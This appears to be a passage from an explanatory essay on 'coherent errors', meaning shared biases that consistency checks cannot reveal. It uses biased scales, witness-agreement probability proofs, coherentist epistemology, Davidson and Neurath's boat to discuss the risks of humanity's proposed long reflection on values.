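# Coherent but mistaken outcomes that internal error detection cannot see

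## What makes an outcome coherent but mistaken?

A coherent error is a mistake that leaves a set of beliefs or values consistent, so none of the holder's checks detect it. A *reflection process* is any procedure by which a person, group or machine revises beliefs or values by examining them. Its *starting point* is the set of beliefs, values and rules of revision it begins with. Some flaws in a starting point eventually cause problems that the process encounters, while others cause none.

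Suppose a person who weighs exactly 70 kg steps onto ten bathroom scales. A wrong factory setting makes all ten read about 2 kg too high, and each reading also varies randomly with a standard deviation of about 0.1 kg. The readings are 71.9, 72.1, 72.0 and so on, with an average of 72.0 kg. The standard error of that average, which measures how far chance alone is likely to have moved it, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of readings, or 0.1/√10 ≈ 0.03 kg. A statistician who assumes the scales are accurate will therefore report 72.0 kg, give or take 0.06 kg, even though the true weight is about sixty standard errors away. Using a thousand scales with the same wrong setting would reduce the standard error to 0.003 kg, but the average would still be about 72 kg.

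Each reading can be written as *x* = *w* + *b* + *e*, where *w* is the true weight, *b* the bias common to all the scales and *e* the random error of that reading. Subtracting one reading from another cancels both *w* and *b*, leaving only the difference between two random errors. Every measure of agreement, including the range, the standard deviation and the standard error, depends only on such differences. Agreement among the ten scales therefore measures only their random scatter, however large the bias is. The average includes the bias, but only in the sum *w* + *b*, so the readings fit a true weight of 70 and a bias of 2 as well as they fit 72 and 0 or 68 and 4.

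The official vocabulary of measurement, which the international committee JCGM maintains, defines random and systematic error against different reference values. Random error is the departure from the average that an infinite series of repeats would give, so repetition supplies the reference value. The reference value for systematic error is the true value, a measurement standard of negligible uncertainty, or a conventional value, and repetition supplies none of these. The National Cancer Institute's *Types of Measurement Error* states that repeat measures in dietary surveys cannot reduce or eliminate systematic error.

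### Errors that show and errors that do not

The 2 kg error would be easy to find if only one scale had it. Nine scales would show about 70 kg and the tenth 72 kg, a contradiction twenty times larger than the scatter. A scale with a loose spring might show 72 kg and then 69 kg a minute later, and that instability would also reveal a fault. The error could also cause a failed prediction if the person expected a clinic's certified balance to read 72.0 kg and it read 70.0 kg.

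Contradiction, instability and failed prediction are all mismatches between two things being compared, and an error can cause a mismatch only if it affects the two differently. If a belief and its check are off by the same amount in the same direction, they agree and the check passes. The size of the error hardly matters. For example, someone who predicts tomorrow's reading on the same ten scales will correctly predict 72.0. This kind of error is a *shared bias*, which pushes several sources or checks in the same direction and, unlike random error, does not average out.

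If the bias is a constant offset, an empty scale reveals it by showing 2.0 instead of zero. This test works because we already know the correct reading is zero, and that knowledge didn't come from the scale. More generally, according to teaching material from Iowa State University, observing a pattern in the error requires some knowledge of the true value, and the boundary between systematic and random error depends largely on what we know.

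### Basic terms

An *internal signal* is evidence of error that a process can obtain using only its own contents and standards, such as the spread of the ten readings. An *external check* is a comparison with something whose result the process does not determine, such as the clinic's balance. *Ground truth* means the correct answers against which someone could score the outputs, where such answers exist and are available.

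*Coherent*, in its weakest sense, means free of contradiction. In a stronger sense, the parts also support one another, as a motive, a fingerprint and a witness do in a detective's case. The standard is stricter for degrees of belief, which must obey the laws of probability to be coherent. A *credence* is a degree of belief expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A person with credence 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain is incoherent, because the two must add up to 1. A reasoner's credences before taking in the evidence are the *prior*.

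*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. For example, 70 percent of the claims that a well-calibrated person gives a probability of 70 percent turn out true. Coherent credences can still be badly calibrated. Someone in a desert town who every morning gives rain a credence of 0.9 and dry weather 0.1 breaks no law of probability, but it rains far less often than they predict. The credences are enough to check for coherence, but checking calibration also requires knowing how often it rained.

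Two more terms describe what went wrong for the statistician. Sources are *conditionally independent* if, given the truth, one source's report doesn't change the probability of another's. The ten scales are not conditionally independent for anyone who doesn't know the factory setting. If a person weighs 70 kg, a first reading of 72.0 makes a second reading near 72.0 far more likely. The statistician considered every possible weight, but not the possibility that the scales were faulty. A set of hypotheses that leaves out the truth is a *misspecified model*.

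A more careful statistician would use a prior that allows for a bias common to all the scales, say one centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 kg. Then, without other information about the person's weight, the uncertainty about that weight stays at about 1 kg however many scales there are. This is a much better report, but the 1 kg figure came from the prior, and no number of readings on these scales could show whether it should have been 0.1 kg or 5 kg.

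### The long reflection

The problem becomes serious when a great deal depends on the result and nobody has a known correct answer to check it against. Both are true of the *long reflection*, a proposal that humanity should deliberate about its values for a long time before making choices it cannot undo. The philosopher Toby Ord set it out in *The Precipice* (2020), in a passage that *For A Deep Reflection* quotes. The post *What is existential security* explains that, in Ord's plan, humanity first reduces the risk of permanent catastrophe to a low level and keeps it low, then reflects, then works to achieve its potential.

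William MacAskill, another philosopher, had described the idea two years earlier. The forum writer MichaelA (2020) collected his statements in *Quotes about the long reflection*. In one, MacAskill imagines perhaps ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is of value. His reason was that people have been confidently wrong about morality in the past. Aristotle was very able and morally serious, yet he thought slavery was justified because some people could not have good things in life without it. MacAskill infers that people today probably hold views that are just as bad.

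His later book *What We Owe the Future* raises the same concern about *value lock-in*, the lasting entrenchment of one set of values. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), he prefers locking in open-minded values to locking in narrow ones, but would rather remove the risk of lock-in altogether. The summary of his February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin gives a reason that closely fits the example of the scales: locking in today's best guesses forever risks locking in errors that we cannot yet see.

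The EA Forum's *Long reflection* lists estimates of the time needed, from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's million years. Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, reports an impression that thinkers in the field now take weeks or months seriously, assuming AI would do much of the thinking. Ord, however, writes in the discussion under *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a 2026 post on the same subject, that the reflection should come before superintelligent AI and ideally last thousands of years.

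The economist Robin Hanson objects that small correlated choices add up to irreversible change all the time. Preventing that for centuries, according to the excerpts in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, would take far more intrusive global coordination than preventing a few particular disasters. Ord replies that neither he nor MacAskill proposed stopping all change; they proposed stopping only radical steps such as superintelligence or settlement of the galaxy. The EA Forum entry records another objection, more directly relevant to coherent error, that making the world safe enough to reflect would itself require large irreversible decisions about matters such as global governance and cognitive enhancement. If so, people would settle part of the starting point before they began to examine it.

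*Reflective Equilibria and the Hunt for a Formalized Pragmatism* contrasts forecasts, which the actual outcome can show to be wrong, with normative questions, which have no observable ground truth. In population ethics, the study of how to value worlds with different numbers of people, consistent theories can reach opposite conclusions. If a billion people each have a welfare of 0.5 on some scale, totalism adds up their welfare and values the population at plus 500 million. A critical-level view with a threshold of 1 adds up each person's welfare minus the threshold and gets minus 500 million. Neither calculation contains a contradiction, and no observation can show which value is correct.

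MacAskill hopes that, if there is a correct moral view, very well-informed people with a vast amount of time would converge on it. If they didn't, he would be more doubtful that there is a fact of the matter. That doubt is reasonable, but convergence should be treated with care as a sign that a view is correct. People who reflect together share an evolved psychology and much of their history, so they could converge on the same mistake. MacAskill told the Dwarkesh Podcast that what is morally right is only one of many influences on what people believe, and a weak one.

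If people construct their values, there is less room for coherent error, but some remains. Some philosophers would say that a coherent outcome cannot be mistaken. One commenter on the 2026 post, sympathetic to the view that values are constructed, holds that whatever a person arrives at through a process they endorse is what they truly value. But the same commenter admits to not knowing which process they would endorse, and describes choosing one as partly an attempt at discovery, so they could still choose badly.

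### Where a flaw can sit

A reflection can be flawed in its inputs, its rules of revision, or its standard for when to stop. The wrong factory setting and Aristotle's assumption about who may serve whom are both flawed inputs. Moral philosophers commonly adjust general principles and judgements about cases until they fit together, a state known as reflective equilibrium, but a judgement that everyone starts with can survive that adjustment unchanged. Adding people does not help if they tend towards the same error. If each of 101 judges, deciding independently, has a 45 percent chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right only about 16 percent of the time. With 1,001 such judges, it is right less than once in a thousand times.

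Good inputs do not protect against a bad rule. If one of the ten faulty scales is replaced with a sound one, nine readings cluster near 72 and one shows 70.0. The common rule of discarding any reading far from the rest then throws out the only correct one. In moral reflection, the rules include what to read first, whose arguments to take seriously and which changes of mind count as learning. Another commenter on the 2026 post points out that everything a person learns frames what they learn later, so slight variants of one procedure can end in sharp disagreement. In an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Torges asks which procedure to trust when this happens, and finds that a rule for combining their results only raises the question of which combining rule to trust.

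The stopping standard is easier to overlook. Suppose the statistician stops once the standard error falls below 0.05 kg. That happens at the fifth scale, when the answer is still 2 kg off. The discussion of the 2026 post gives an arithmetical parallel. Someone has to find the prime factors of an enormous number, quickly finds 2 and 7, and then searches for a hundred years without finding another. They propose 2 × 7 × *A*, where *A* is the huge number left over. Multiplying these gives exactly the original number, and no step contains a slip, but *A* is not prime. A careful searcher would have known that the work was unfinished, because quick tests can show that a number is composite without finding its factors, whereas nobody has such a test for moral reflection.

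Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* proposes starting a period of reflection with something modest, such as a one-month pause in frontier AI development, and letting the decision-makers extend it whenever they see the need. This is far more practical than a pause of centuries, and the decision-makers would know more each time. But it works only if they are wise enough at the end of each period to see that they should continue. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, the post Ord was commenting on, Wei Dai lists poor calibration about our own philosophical competence among humanity's flaws, and he warns in the discussion that people may end the process early out of collective overconfidence.

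Dai also fears that the process could settle into a "basin of attraction", a region of opinion from which further reflection keeps leading to the same wrong place. Ord is more hopeful because he expects such traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them, and he points to three thousand years of moral progress without any formal procedure. The abolition of slavery is strong evidence that people can correct a grave error that able thinkers once defended. It is weaker evidence that reflection generally moves towards the truth, because we judge such changes to be progress by values that the same history produced.

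## Does the agreement of beliefs with one another show that they are true?

Ten scales with the same wrong setting agree with one another and are all wrong. A person's beliefs are more complicated because they also explain and support one another, so one might expect a false belief to conflict with some of the others. *Coherentists* go further and hold that beliefs are justified by fitting together. If they are right, we have some reason to trust the result of a reflection process when the beliefs it produces fit together.

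Coherentism is a theory of what justifies a belief, in the sense of making it proper to hold for someone who wants the truth. It is easily confused with the coherence theory of truth, which holds that a proposition is true because it belongs to a suitable coherent system. That theory would leave very little room for coherent error. *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, Erik Olsson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (revised September 2025), reports that modern coherentists typically do not hold it. They either think that a true belief corresponds to the facts or take the notion of truth for granted, so they need some reason to think that coherent beliefs tend to be true.

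### Justification without foundations

Coherentism is one answer to the old problem that the reasons for a belief need reasons of their own. Lucy believes that she will pass tomorrow's exam because she believes that she has prepared well and did well in earlier ones, but those beliefs need reasons too, and so on without end. Foundationalists stop the regress at beliefs that need no support from other beliefs, such as those that come straight from experience. Coherentists doubt that an experience can justify a belief, or that such beliefs could support everything else we know. But reasoning in a circle doesn't solve the problem either, since defending C by B, B by A and A by C justifies none of them.

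Laurence BonJour's solution, in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), was that justification belongs first to a whole system of beliefs. A system is justified if it is sufficiently coherent, and a single belief is justified by its place in such a system. BonJour required the system to be logically consistent. Its coherence rises with the number and strength of the inferences connecting its beliefs, and falls if the system splits into unconnected parts or contains unexplained anomalies. He said little about how to weigh these criteria when they conflict.

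Keith Lehrer, another coherentist, treats coherence as a relation between one claim and a person's background beliefs. A person is justified in accepting a claim if what they already accept lets them answer every objection to it. Suppose a woman sees a tree, and a critic objects that she is hallucinating, or that she could not tell if she were. She can reply from what she accepts about her eyesight and her state of mind. Likewise, a statistician who accepts that the ten scales are accurate can answer every objection to the figure of 72 kg.

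### Novels and rival systems

The *isolation objection* is that coherence is a relation among beliefs, so it is hard to see how it could be evidence about the world outside them. The philosopher C. I. Lewis pointed out in 1946 that a novel, however detailed and consistent, gives no reason to think its events happened.

The *alternative systems objection* is that for any coherent system of beliefs there could be another that is just as coherent and contradicts it. For example, suppose a long story is about identical twins, Anna and Beth, one of whom robbed a bank. Exchanging their names throughout produces a second story that contradicts the first about who robbed it. If nothing else distinguishes the twins, every inference and explanation in the first story has a counterpart in the second, so the two are equally coherent. If coherence were enough for justification, a person who believed either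 story would be justified.

Most coherentists reply by giving a special role to beliefs that are close to experience. BonJour called these beliefs *cognitively spontaneous* because they occur to a person without inference, like the belief that there is a red book on the desk. Under his Observation Requirement, a justified system must contain laws that attribute high reliability to a reasonable variety of such beliefs. The person does not choose what they will observe next, so new observations can conflict with a false theory. BonJour argued that if a system meets this requirement and stays coherent and stable over a long period, its beliefs are likely to be true.

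The requirement deals well with novels, because their readers do not find themselves observing the events. It helps much less with a shared bias. Someone who steps onto the ten faulty scales every morning for twenty years will form thousands of stable, consistent, spontaneous beliefs about what the dials show, and will be wrong about their weight by 2 kg every time. The person also believes the law that the scales are reliable, and a system needs only to contain such a law to meet the requirement. Roche notes in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* that BonJour later became a foundationalist.

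### Witnesses who agree

Lewis had a more favourable example than the novel, in which several witnesses, none of them very reliable, independently tell the same story. A single report gives the story only slight support. But false witnesses could have told so many different stories that they would be very unlikely to agree by chance, so their agreement can make the story highly probable. Lewis insisted that this works only if each report has some credibility by itself, however little. BonJour thought this condition unnecessary. He wrote that as long as the witnesses are independent, enough agreement leaves truth-telling as the only available explanation, even if the individual reports initially deserve no credit.

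Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, proved that Lewis was right, extending an earlier proof by Michael Huemer. Let A be the claim that Smith committed a robbery, E1 the first witness's report that A, and E2 the second witness's report that A. The proof assumes that the reports are conditionally independent:

P(E2 | E1, A) = P(E2 | A) and P(E2 | E1, not-A) = P(E2 | not-A).

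The first report may still lead us to expect the second, but only by making us think that Smith is guilty. The other assumption is that each report is worthless by itself:

P(A | E1) = P(A) and P(A | E2) = P(A).

The conclusion follows in four steps that use Bayes' theorem, which relates the probability of a claim given some evidence to the probability of the evidence given the claim.

1. Learning E1 does not change the probability of A, so by Bayes' theorem learning A does not change the probability of E1. Hence P(E1 | A) = P(E1 | not-A) = P(E1), which means that the first witness accuses Smith equally often whether or not he is guilty. The same is true of the second witness.
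2. Conditional independence allows us to multiply, so P(E1, E2 | A) = P(E1 | A) × P(E2 | A) = P(E1) × P(E2). For not-A the result is the same.
3. The pair of reports is thus equally likely whether A is true or false, and P(E1, E2) is also P(E1) × P(E2).
4. By Bayes' theorem, P(A | E1, E2) = P(A) × P(E1, E2 | A) / P(E1, E2). The numerator and denominator of the fraction are equal, so P(A | E1, E2) = P(A).

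Further witnesses of the same kind change nothing.

To see how much depends on the assumptions, suppose that Smith is one of ten equally likely suspects, so that P(A) = 0.1, and that ten witnesses independently accuse him. The odds of his guilt start at 1 to 9. Each accusation multiplies them by the probability that a witness would accuse Smith if he were guilty, divided by the probability that the witness would accuse him if he were innocent. If those probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, each accusation multiplies the odds by 1.5, and ten multiply them by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 57.7. The new odds are 57.7 to 9, a probability of about 0.87.

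| Probability that a witness accuses Smith | P(A) after one report | P(A) after ten agreeing reports |
|---|---|---|
| The same whether he is guilty or innocent | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 if guilty, 0.4 if innocent, independently | 0.14 | 0.87 |
| 0.51 if guilty, 0.49 if innocent, independently | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 0.6 if guilty, 0.4 if innocent, but nine witnesses copy the first | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.4 if guilty, 0.6 if innocent, independently | 0.07 | 0.002 |

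The court hears the same ten accusations in every row, and they agree perfectly. The rows differ in how the reports are related to the facts and to one another, which a transcript of the accusations would not show. Lewis thought it absurd that unreliable reporters could serve the truth by getting together and making their stories match. Copying is the most obvious way for reports to lose their independence, but they also lose it when they share a common cause. For example, ten witnesses who have never met can all accuse Smith because a newspaper printed his photograph.

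The row with 0.51 and 0.49 shows why Olsson thought that Lewis was also too optimistic. Lewis wanted to use coherence to justify our trust in memory. He held that nobody could say how credible a single memory is, but that any credibility above zero was enough. But about a hundred witnesses of the 0.51 kind provide only as much support as ten of the 0.6 kind, so someone who knows only that credibility is above zero cannot tell whether ten agreeing reports are nearly decisive or nearly useless.

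### Why BonJour's view seems right

Many people share BonJour's intuition. Suppose we have no more reason to think witnesses are liars than truth-tellers. We seem to give them no credit at all, yet if a few of them independently picked Smith from ten suspects, they would be very persuasive.

Olsson and Tomoji Shogenji, whose explanation Roche sets out, found the mistake in the starting assumption that a witness is equally likely to be a truth-teller or a liar. If Smith is guilty, a truth-teller will certainly name him and a liar will not. If he is innocent, only a liar will name him, and a liar who picks at random has nine wrong names to choose from. On this assumption, a witness names Smith with probability 1/2 if he is guilty and 1/18 if he is innocent, a ratio of nine. One report raises the probability of guilt from 0.1 to 0.5, and a second independent report raises it to 0.9. The assumption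 seems neutral, but it treats the witnesses' reports as strong evidence. A report would have no value as evidence only if the witness were nine times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller.

Roche defends BonJour by reading him as saying that a report has no credibility when it is as likely to be false as true, and negative credibility when it is more likely to be false. BonJour's claim then does not conflict with Lewis's. After one accusation by a 0.6 witness, Smith is still probably innocent, but ten such accusations make him probably guilty. Roche adds that coherentists need only deny that a lone belief is *justified*. They can accept that it raises the probability of what is believed, as when a man who is reliably clairvoyant but doesn't know it comes to believe that the President is in New York. Olsson objects that BonJour's theory was supposed to differ from Lewis's by doing without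 individual credibility. Roche's reading is more charitable to BonJour, but it still requires individual credibility before agreement can add to it, and that requirement is what matters for coherent error.

Agreement can also be evidence that the witnesses are reliable. In *Coherence & Confirmation* (2021), Ted Poston describes a model of Olsson's in which the witnesses are either all perfectly reliable or all naming suspects at random. If the chance that they are reliable starts at 0.2 and two of them name Smith, that chance rises to 0.71 and the probability of his guilt to 0.74. If ten name him, he is almost certainly guilty. BonJour probably had this in mind, since such agreement would be very unlikely among people who were guessing.

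But the model leaves out shared bias. If we keep the 0.2 chance that the witnesses are reliable and add a 0.2 chance that they have all seen a newspaper photograph of one suspect, chosen at random, and will name that person, a 0.6 chance remains that they are guessing. When two witnesses name Smith, the probability of his guilt is now only 0.49. It is 0.55 with ten witnesses, and still 0.55 with a thousand. The first few agreeing reports make guessing very unlikely, but after that each further report is equally likely whether the witnesses are reliable or misled. Statisticians who estimate accuracy from patterns of agreement face the same difficulty and have to make assumptions about common causes.

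### Attempts to avoid the proof

Huemer, who had published the first version of the proof in 1997 as a refutation of coherentism, withdrew that conclusion in 2011. He summarises his reasons in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* Conditional independence, he now thinks, is stronger than a coherentist needs. It is enough that, given the first witness's accusation, the second is more likely to agree if the accusation is true than if it is false:

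P(E2 | E1, A) > P(E2 | E1, not-A).

Reports that are not evidence individually can then be evidence together. In an extreme case, each of two witnesses accuses Smith half the time, whether or not he is guilty. If he is guilty, they both accuse him or both stay silent, and if he is innocent, exactly one of them accuses him. One witness's report alone is no evidence either way, but two accusations prove his guilt, and so do two silences. Huemer noticed that his weaker condition always has some consequence of this kind, and assumed that coherentists would not want it.

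He therefore also redefined a worthless report as one that leaves the probability of A unchanged when the other witness does not join in, so that P(A | E1, not-E2) = P(A). This removes the problem with silence, and the whole set of conditions is consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a critic could still ask for a proof that the new conditions guarantee justification by coherence. A short calculation with Bayes' theorem shows that they do, but also that each report raises the probability of A when we don't yet know what the other witness will say. The 0.6 witnesses in the table meet Huemer's new conditions exactly. If one accuses Smith and the other doesn't, the factors of 1.5 and 1/1.5 cancel and the probability stays at 0.1. Lewis would have called these witnesses slightly credible, so the new definition hardly shows that agreement can create credibility from nothing.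 Huemer still finds coherentism implausible.

Another question is how anyone would know that the weaker condition holds. Huemer (2006) had already mentioned this condition in *Against Coherence*, a review of Olsson's book of the same name, and remarked that a coherentist would find it no easier to justify than the two assumptions it replaces.

A more radical reply is to stop using probability to measure support. Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, uses ECHO, a model by the philosopher Paul Thagard that divides a set of claims into accepted and rejected ones so as to satisfy as many constraints as possible. Accepting a hypothesis together with what it explains satisfies a constraint, and so does accepting one of two conflicting hypotheses and rejecting the other. With one report from an unknown witness, the hypotheses that the witness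 is truthful and that the witness is misleading tie at 2. With two agreeing witnesses who have had no observed contact, Poston lets truthfulness and independence together explain the agreement, while misleading witnesses would also have to be colluding. Independence also explains the lack of contact, which collusion doesn't. The best division accepts that both witnesses are truthful, with a score of 12. In this model, two agreeing reports can therefore provide support even though one report alone provides none, as BonJour thought.

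The result depends on which hypotheses are included. Poston's misleading witnesses can agree only by colluding. If we add the hypothesis that one photograph misled them both, it explains their agreement and is consistent with their never having met. If it has the same explanatory links as independence, the two hypotheses tie. ECHO can rank truth above collusion because there is evidence against collusion, but there may be no evidence against a shared bias that nobody has thought of.

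In his other paper, Poston still uses probability but argues that agreement can change how strongly each report counts as evidence. He describes seeing an odd shadow in his son's room, hearing the boy say something like "snake" a day later, and then hearing his six-year-old daughter say it while the children played. The first two had not moved him, but the third made him see all three as signs of a snake, and a search found one. He says Olsson's proof applies to a person's credences at one time, whereas in this case the credences changed.

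That is a plausible account of how people think, although each event may have moved him slightly without his noticing. The account is harder to turn into a rule. In Olsson's model, someone whose credence does not change at all after one report must be certain that the witnesses are unreliable, and the standard rule for updating on evidence can never lower a credence of 1. Poston therefore uses a rule that has the reasoner return to their underlying standards of evidence. Those standards are part of the starting point, so they now have to supply what Lewis wanted from individual credibility.

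### Does more coherence make truth more likely?

Coherentists could settle for the view that a more coherent set of claims is always more likely to be true than a less coherent one, other things being equal.

Peter Klein and Ted Warfield objected early on that adding a claim can make a set more coherent without making it more likely to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example. Jane says that Tweety is a bird and Carl says that Tweety cannot fly, two claims that fit together badly. Then Rick says that Tweety is a penguin, which explains how both can be true. The three claims are more coherent than the first two, but the three cannot be more likely to all be true than the two are. Luc Bovens and Olsson replied that this comparison leaves out the evidence that Rick made his report. When an extra report explains the others, the larger set can be more probable given all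 the reports than the smaller set was before.

The impossibility results of the following years take this into account. They assume conditions that should favour coherence, with conditionally independent witnesses who are all somewhat reliable. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, let r stand for the reliability of each witness, from 0 for a worthless one to 1 for a perfect one. If a0 is the prior probability that none of the reported claims is false, a1 that exactly one is, and so on, then the probability that all of three claims are true, given the reports, is

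a0 / [a0 + a1(1 − r) + a2(1 − r)² + a3(1 − r)³].

They compare two sets of three claims. Each set has a prior probability of 0.05 that all its claims are true. The probabilities that exactly one, two or three claims are false are 0.30, 0.10 and 0.55 for the first set, and 0.20, 0.70 and 0.05 for the second. After witnesses with reliability 0.9 report the claims, the probability that all three are true is 0.61 for the first set and 0.65 for the second. At reliability 0.5 the order reverses, and the probabilities are 0.17 and 0.15. If coherence depends only on the claims, it does not change with the reliability of the witnesses. So whichever set we call more coherent, it is less likely than the other to be true at some level of reliability.

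The theorem needs four assumptions: coherence is a function of the probabilities of the claims, it applies to sets of any size, it ranks any two sets, and the more coherent set is more credible when other things are equal. Bovens and Hartmann show that these cannot all hold. They would give up the third and accept that coherence cannot rank some pairs of sets.

Olsson's own theorem uses only two witnesses who both assert A. Suppose a measure gives their agreement different degrees of coherence depending on how probable A was beforehand. Olsson shows that, for some probability that the witnesses are reliable, A ends up less probable in the more coherent case. Like Bovens and Hartmann, he assumes that coherence depends only on the probabilities of the claims, but he does not hold the claims' prior probability fixed because he thinks it cannot be separated from their coherence.

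In *On the alleged impossibility of coherence*, Meijs and Douven (2006) suggest several ways to answer Bovens and Hartmann's counterexamples. A coherentist could call two sets equally coherent whenever the reliability of the witnesses determines which is more probable, which would rule out Bovens and Hartmann's pairs. Or "other things being equal" could mean that each claim in one set has the same prior probability as its counterpart in the other. Meijs and Douven knew of no counterexample under that condition, but they had no proof that none exists. According to the encyclopedia, holding more and more things fixed may make the thesis true by definition.

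Huemer questions the assumption that coherence depends only on what is claimed. When five witnesses each tell the same unlikely story, their agreement is impressive, but one witness who tells it five times has not made it more coherent, although the claims are the same in both cases. This is a good objection to the theorems, and it also means that nobody can judge how impressive an agreement is without knowing where the reports came from.

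As of 2025, philosophers had not agreed on a measure of coherence. Some accept the impossibility results and look for other uses for coherence, while others reject one of the assumptions behind those results. The encyclopedia also reports computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which the more coherent set was usually the more probable one, on almost every established measure. Coherence may therefore be a useful rule of thumb that sometimes fails. The entry's author is a party to the dispute, but he and his critics agree that incoherence is useful, because a contradiction is often a good reason to look for a mistake.

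### Davidson's argument that most beliefs must be true

If agreement can only increase credibility that beliefs already have, coherentists need some other reason to think that beliefs have any. Donald Davidson offered one in his essay *A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge*, where he argued that beliefs are by nature mostly true. He was nonetheless a strict coherentist, who held that only another belief can count as a reason for a belief (quoted in the 2018 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry).

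The argument starts from how we find out what someone believes. Imagine an interpreter meeting a speaker of an unknown language, who says the same word whenever a rabbit runs past. To learn what the word means, the interpreter has to assume that the speaker is usually right about such things, because if the speaker might believe anything, the word could mean anything. Davidson thought this was more than a practical necessity. In the simplest cases, what a belief is about depends on what normally causes it, so a belief that rabbits normally cause is a belief about rabbits. Someone cannot be wrong about nearly everything, because their beliefs would then be about something else.

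This seems to show only that the speaker and the interpreter agree, and both could be wrong. Davidson answered by imagining an interpreter who knows everything about the world and about what causes the speaker to speak. Using the same method, that interpreter would also find the speaker largely right, and since the interpreter knows the truth, the speaker's beliefs would be largely true. Critics replied that we can't learn anything about actual speakers from the mere possibility of such an interpreter. Others imagined that last night scientists removed the brain of a person who had grown up normally and connected it to a computer that feeds it false experiences. This person's words keep the meanings they acquired earlier, so many of the person's new beliefs are false.

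Even if the argument succeeds, it rules out only massive error. Someone who is wrong about their weight by 2 kg has thousands of true beliefs about scales, floors and feet, and these make the false belief a belief about weight. Aristotle likewise had to know a great deal about the enslaved people around him to hold a mistaken view about them. Davidson later tried to extend the argument to values, but it is harder to apply there. An interpreter can see the rabbit that prompts a word, but has no comparable way to see whether slavery is just.

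## Can beliefs repaired one at a time escape a flawed starting point?

If Davidson was right that most of a person's beliefs are true, the person could use the true ones to find and replace the false ones. Otto Neurath, an Austrian economist and philosopher, gave the best-known picture of this kind of correction when he compared people improving their knowledge to sailors rebuilding their ship at sea.

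### Neurath's boat

Neurath first used the ship comparison in 1913, in a long article on how to study war economies. Zovko and Renić (2024) explain in *Neurath's Ship Metaphor* that he was arguing that economists depend heavily on their tradition, and that he criticised Kant for trying to solve problems from the mind alone. In the comparison, sailors replace one plank after another, gradually changing the ship's shape, but they cannot put into harbour and build a new ship from scratch.

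In 1921 Neurath used the ship image against Oswald Spengler, whose bestselling book predicted the downfall of Western civilisation. This time he argued that concepts form a network too large for any thinker to survey at once. He added that sailors who remove a beam must replace it immediately, using the rest of the ship as support, and that they can use driftwood as well as old timber. Thomas Uebel's introduction to Neurath's *Economic Writings* (2004) lists three later uses, the last in 1944.

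The American philosopher W. V. Quine made the image famous in *Word and Object* (1960), although he was already using it in notes from November 1944, as a passage at the front of Verhaegh's *Working from Within* shows. Quine denied that philosophers can judge science from outside it. His ideal philosopher tentatively believes all of current science, but also believes that some unidentified parts of it are wrong. Such a philosopher relies on science to justify relying on science. Verhaegh, in *Boarding Neurath's Boat*, reports that Quine accepted this circularity because he thought there was nothing else to rely on.

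The sailors can replace any part of the ship, including the part they are standing on, so no belief is permanently exempt from revision. But they cannot replace every part at once or work from dry land, so each revision depends on beliefs that nobody is questioning at that moment. The image does not imply that the sailors will find the rotten planks or that their repairs will improve the ship.

### What a repair needs

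Suppose a village's church clock is ten minutes fast, and so are the eight other clocks in the village, because their owners set them by it. To begin a repair, someone needs a belief that conflicts with the time on the clocks, and comparing the clocks with one another will not produce one.

Then a railway opens. The trains are punctual, but by the village clocks every train comes ten minutes late. Like the driftwood in Neurath's image, the railway is new material that the villagers did not make themselves, and it gives them evidence that conflicts with their clocks, which they lacked before. They still need a rule for settling the conflict. If they side with the larger number of agreeing sources, they will trust nine clocks over one railway, conclude that the trains run ten minutes late, and correctly predict when each train will arrive by their clocks.

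According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Otto Neurath*, Neurath held that when an observation report conflicts with a theory, scientists may cancel the report instead of changing the theory. Quine similarly thought that a failed prediction counts against a whole group of beliefs and leaves us free to choose which of them to revise. Both views are sensible, since instruments and witnesses are sometimes wrong. But the result of a repair then depends on the rule for choosing what to revise, and if that rule is biased in the same direction as the flawed belief, the belief will survive the conflict.

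A repair also works only if people are willing to live with each intermediate state. If one villager works out the truth and starts to correct the nine clocks one by one, the number of pairs that disagree, out of 36, changes as follows.

| Clocks corrected | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that disagree | 0 | 8 | 14 | 18 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 14 | 8 | 0 |

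Each of the first four corrections increases the disagreement among the village's nine clocks, and the fifth leaves it unchanged. If the villagers accept only changes that reduce disagreement, they will put the first corrected clock back to the wrong time. The same policy would have corrected every clock if five had been right from the start, because each further correction would have reduced the disagreement, but with only four right it leads to all nine being wrong.

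Repairing beliefs one at a time therefore works when errors are scattered among a majority of sound beliefs, but errors from a shared bias are not scattered this way. Having mostly true beliefs, as Davidson argued we do, does not help if the false ones all concern the same subject.

Zovko and Renić object that Neurath's method would sink a real ship, because water would pour in as soon as the sailors removed a plank. They are complaining about philosophers who know nothing of seafaring, but their objection also illustrates the problem of intermediate states. Neurath's instruction to put in the new beam at once works for a single missing beam, but not for beams that fit only if their neighbours change too. Similarly, a corrected clock matches the others in the village only once most of them are correct.

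If the villagers tolerated disagreement for a while, they could reach the right time, but they could also reach a time 25 minutes slow, where again no pairs would disagree.

### A reasoner who expects failure to turn into success

The clocks by themselves gave no sign of trouble. A flawed rule can also survive when signs of trouble arrive every day.

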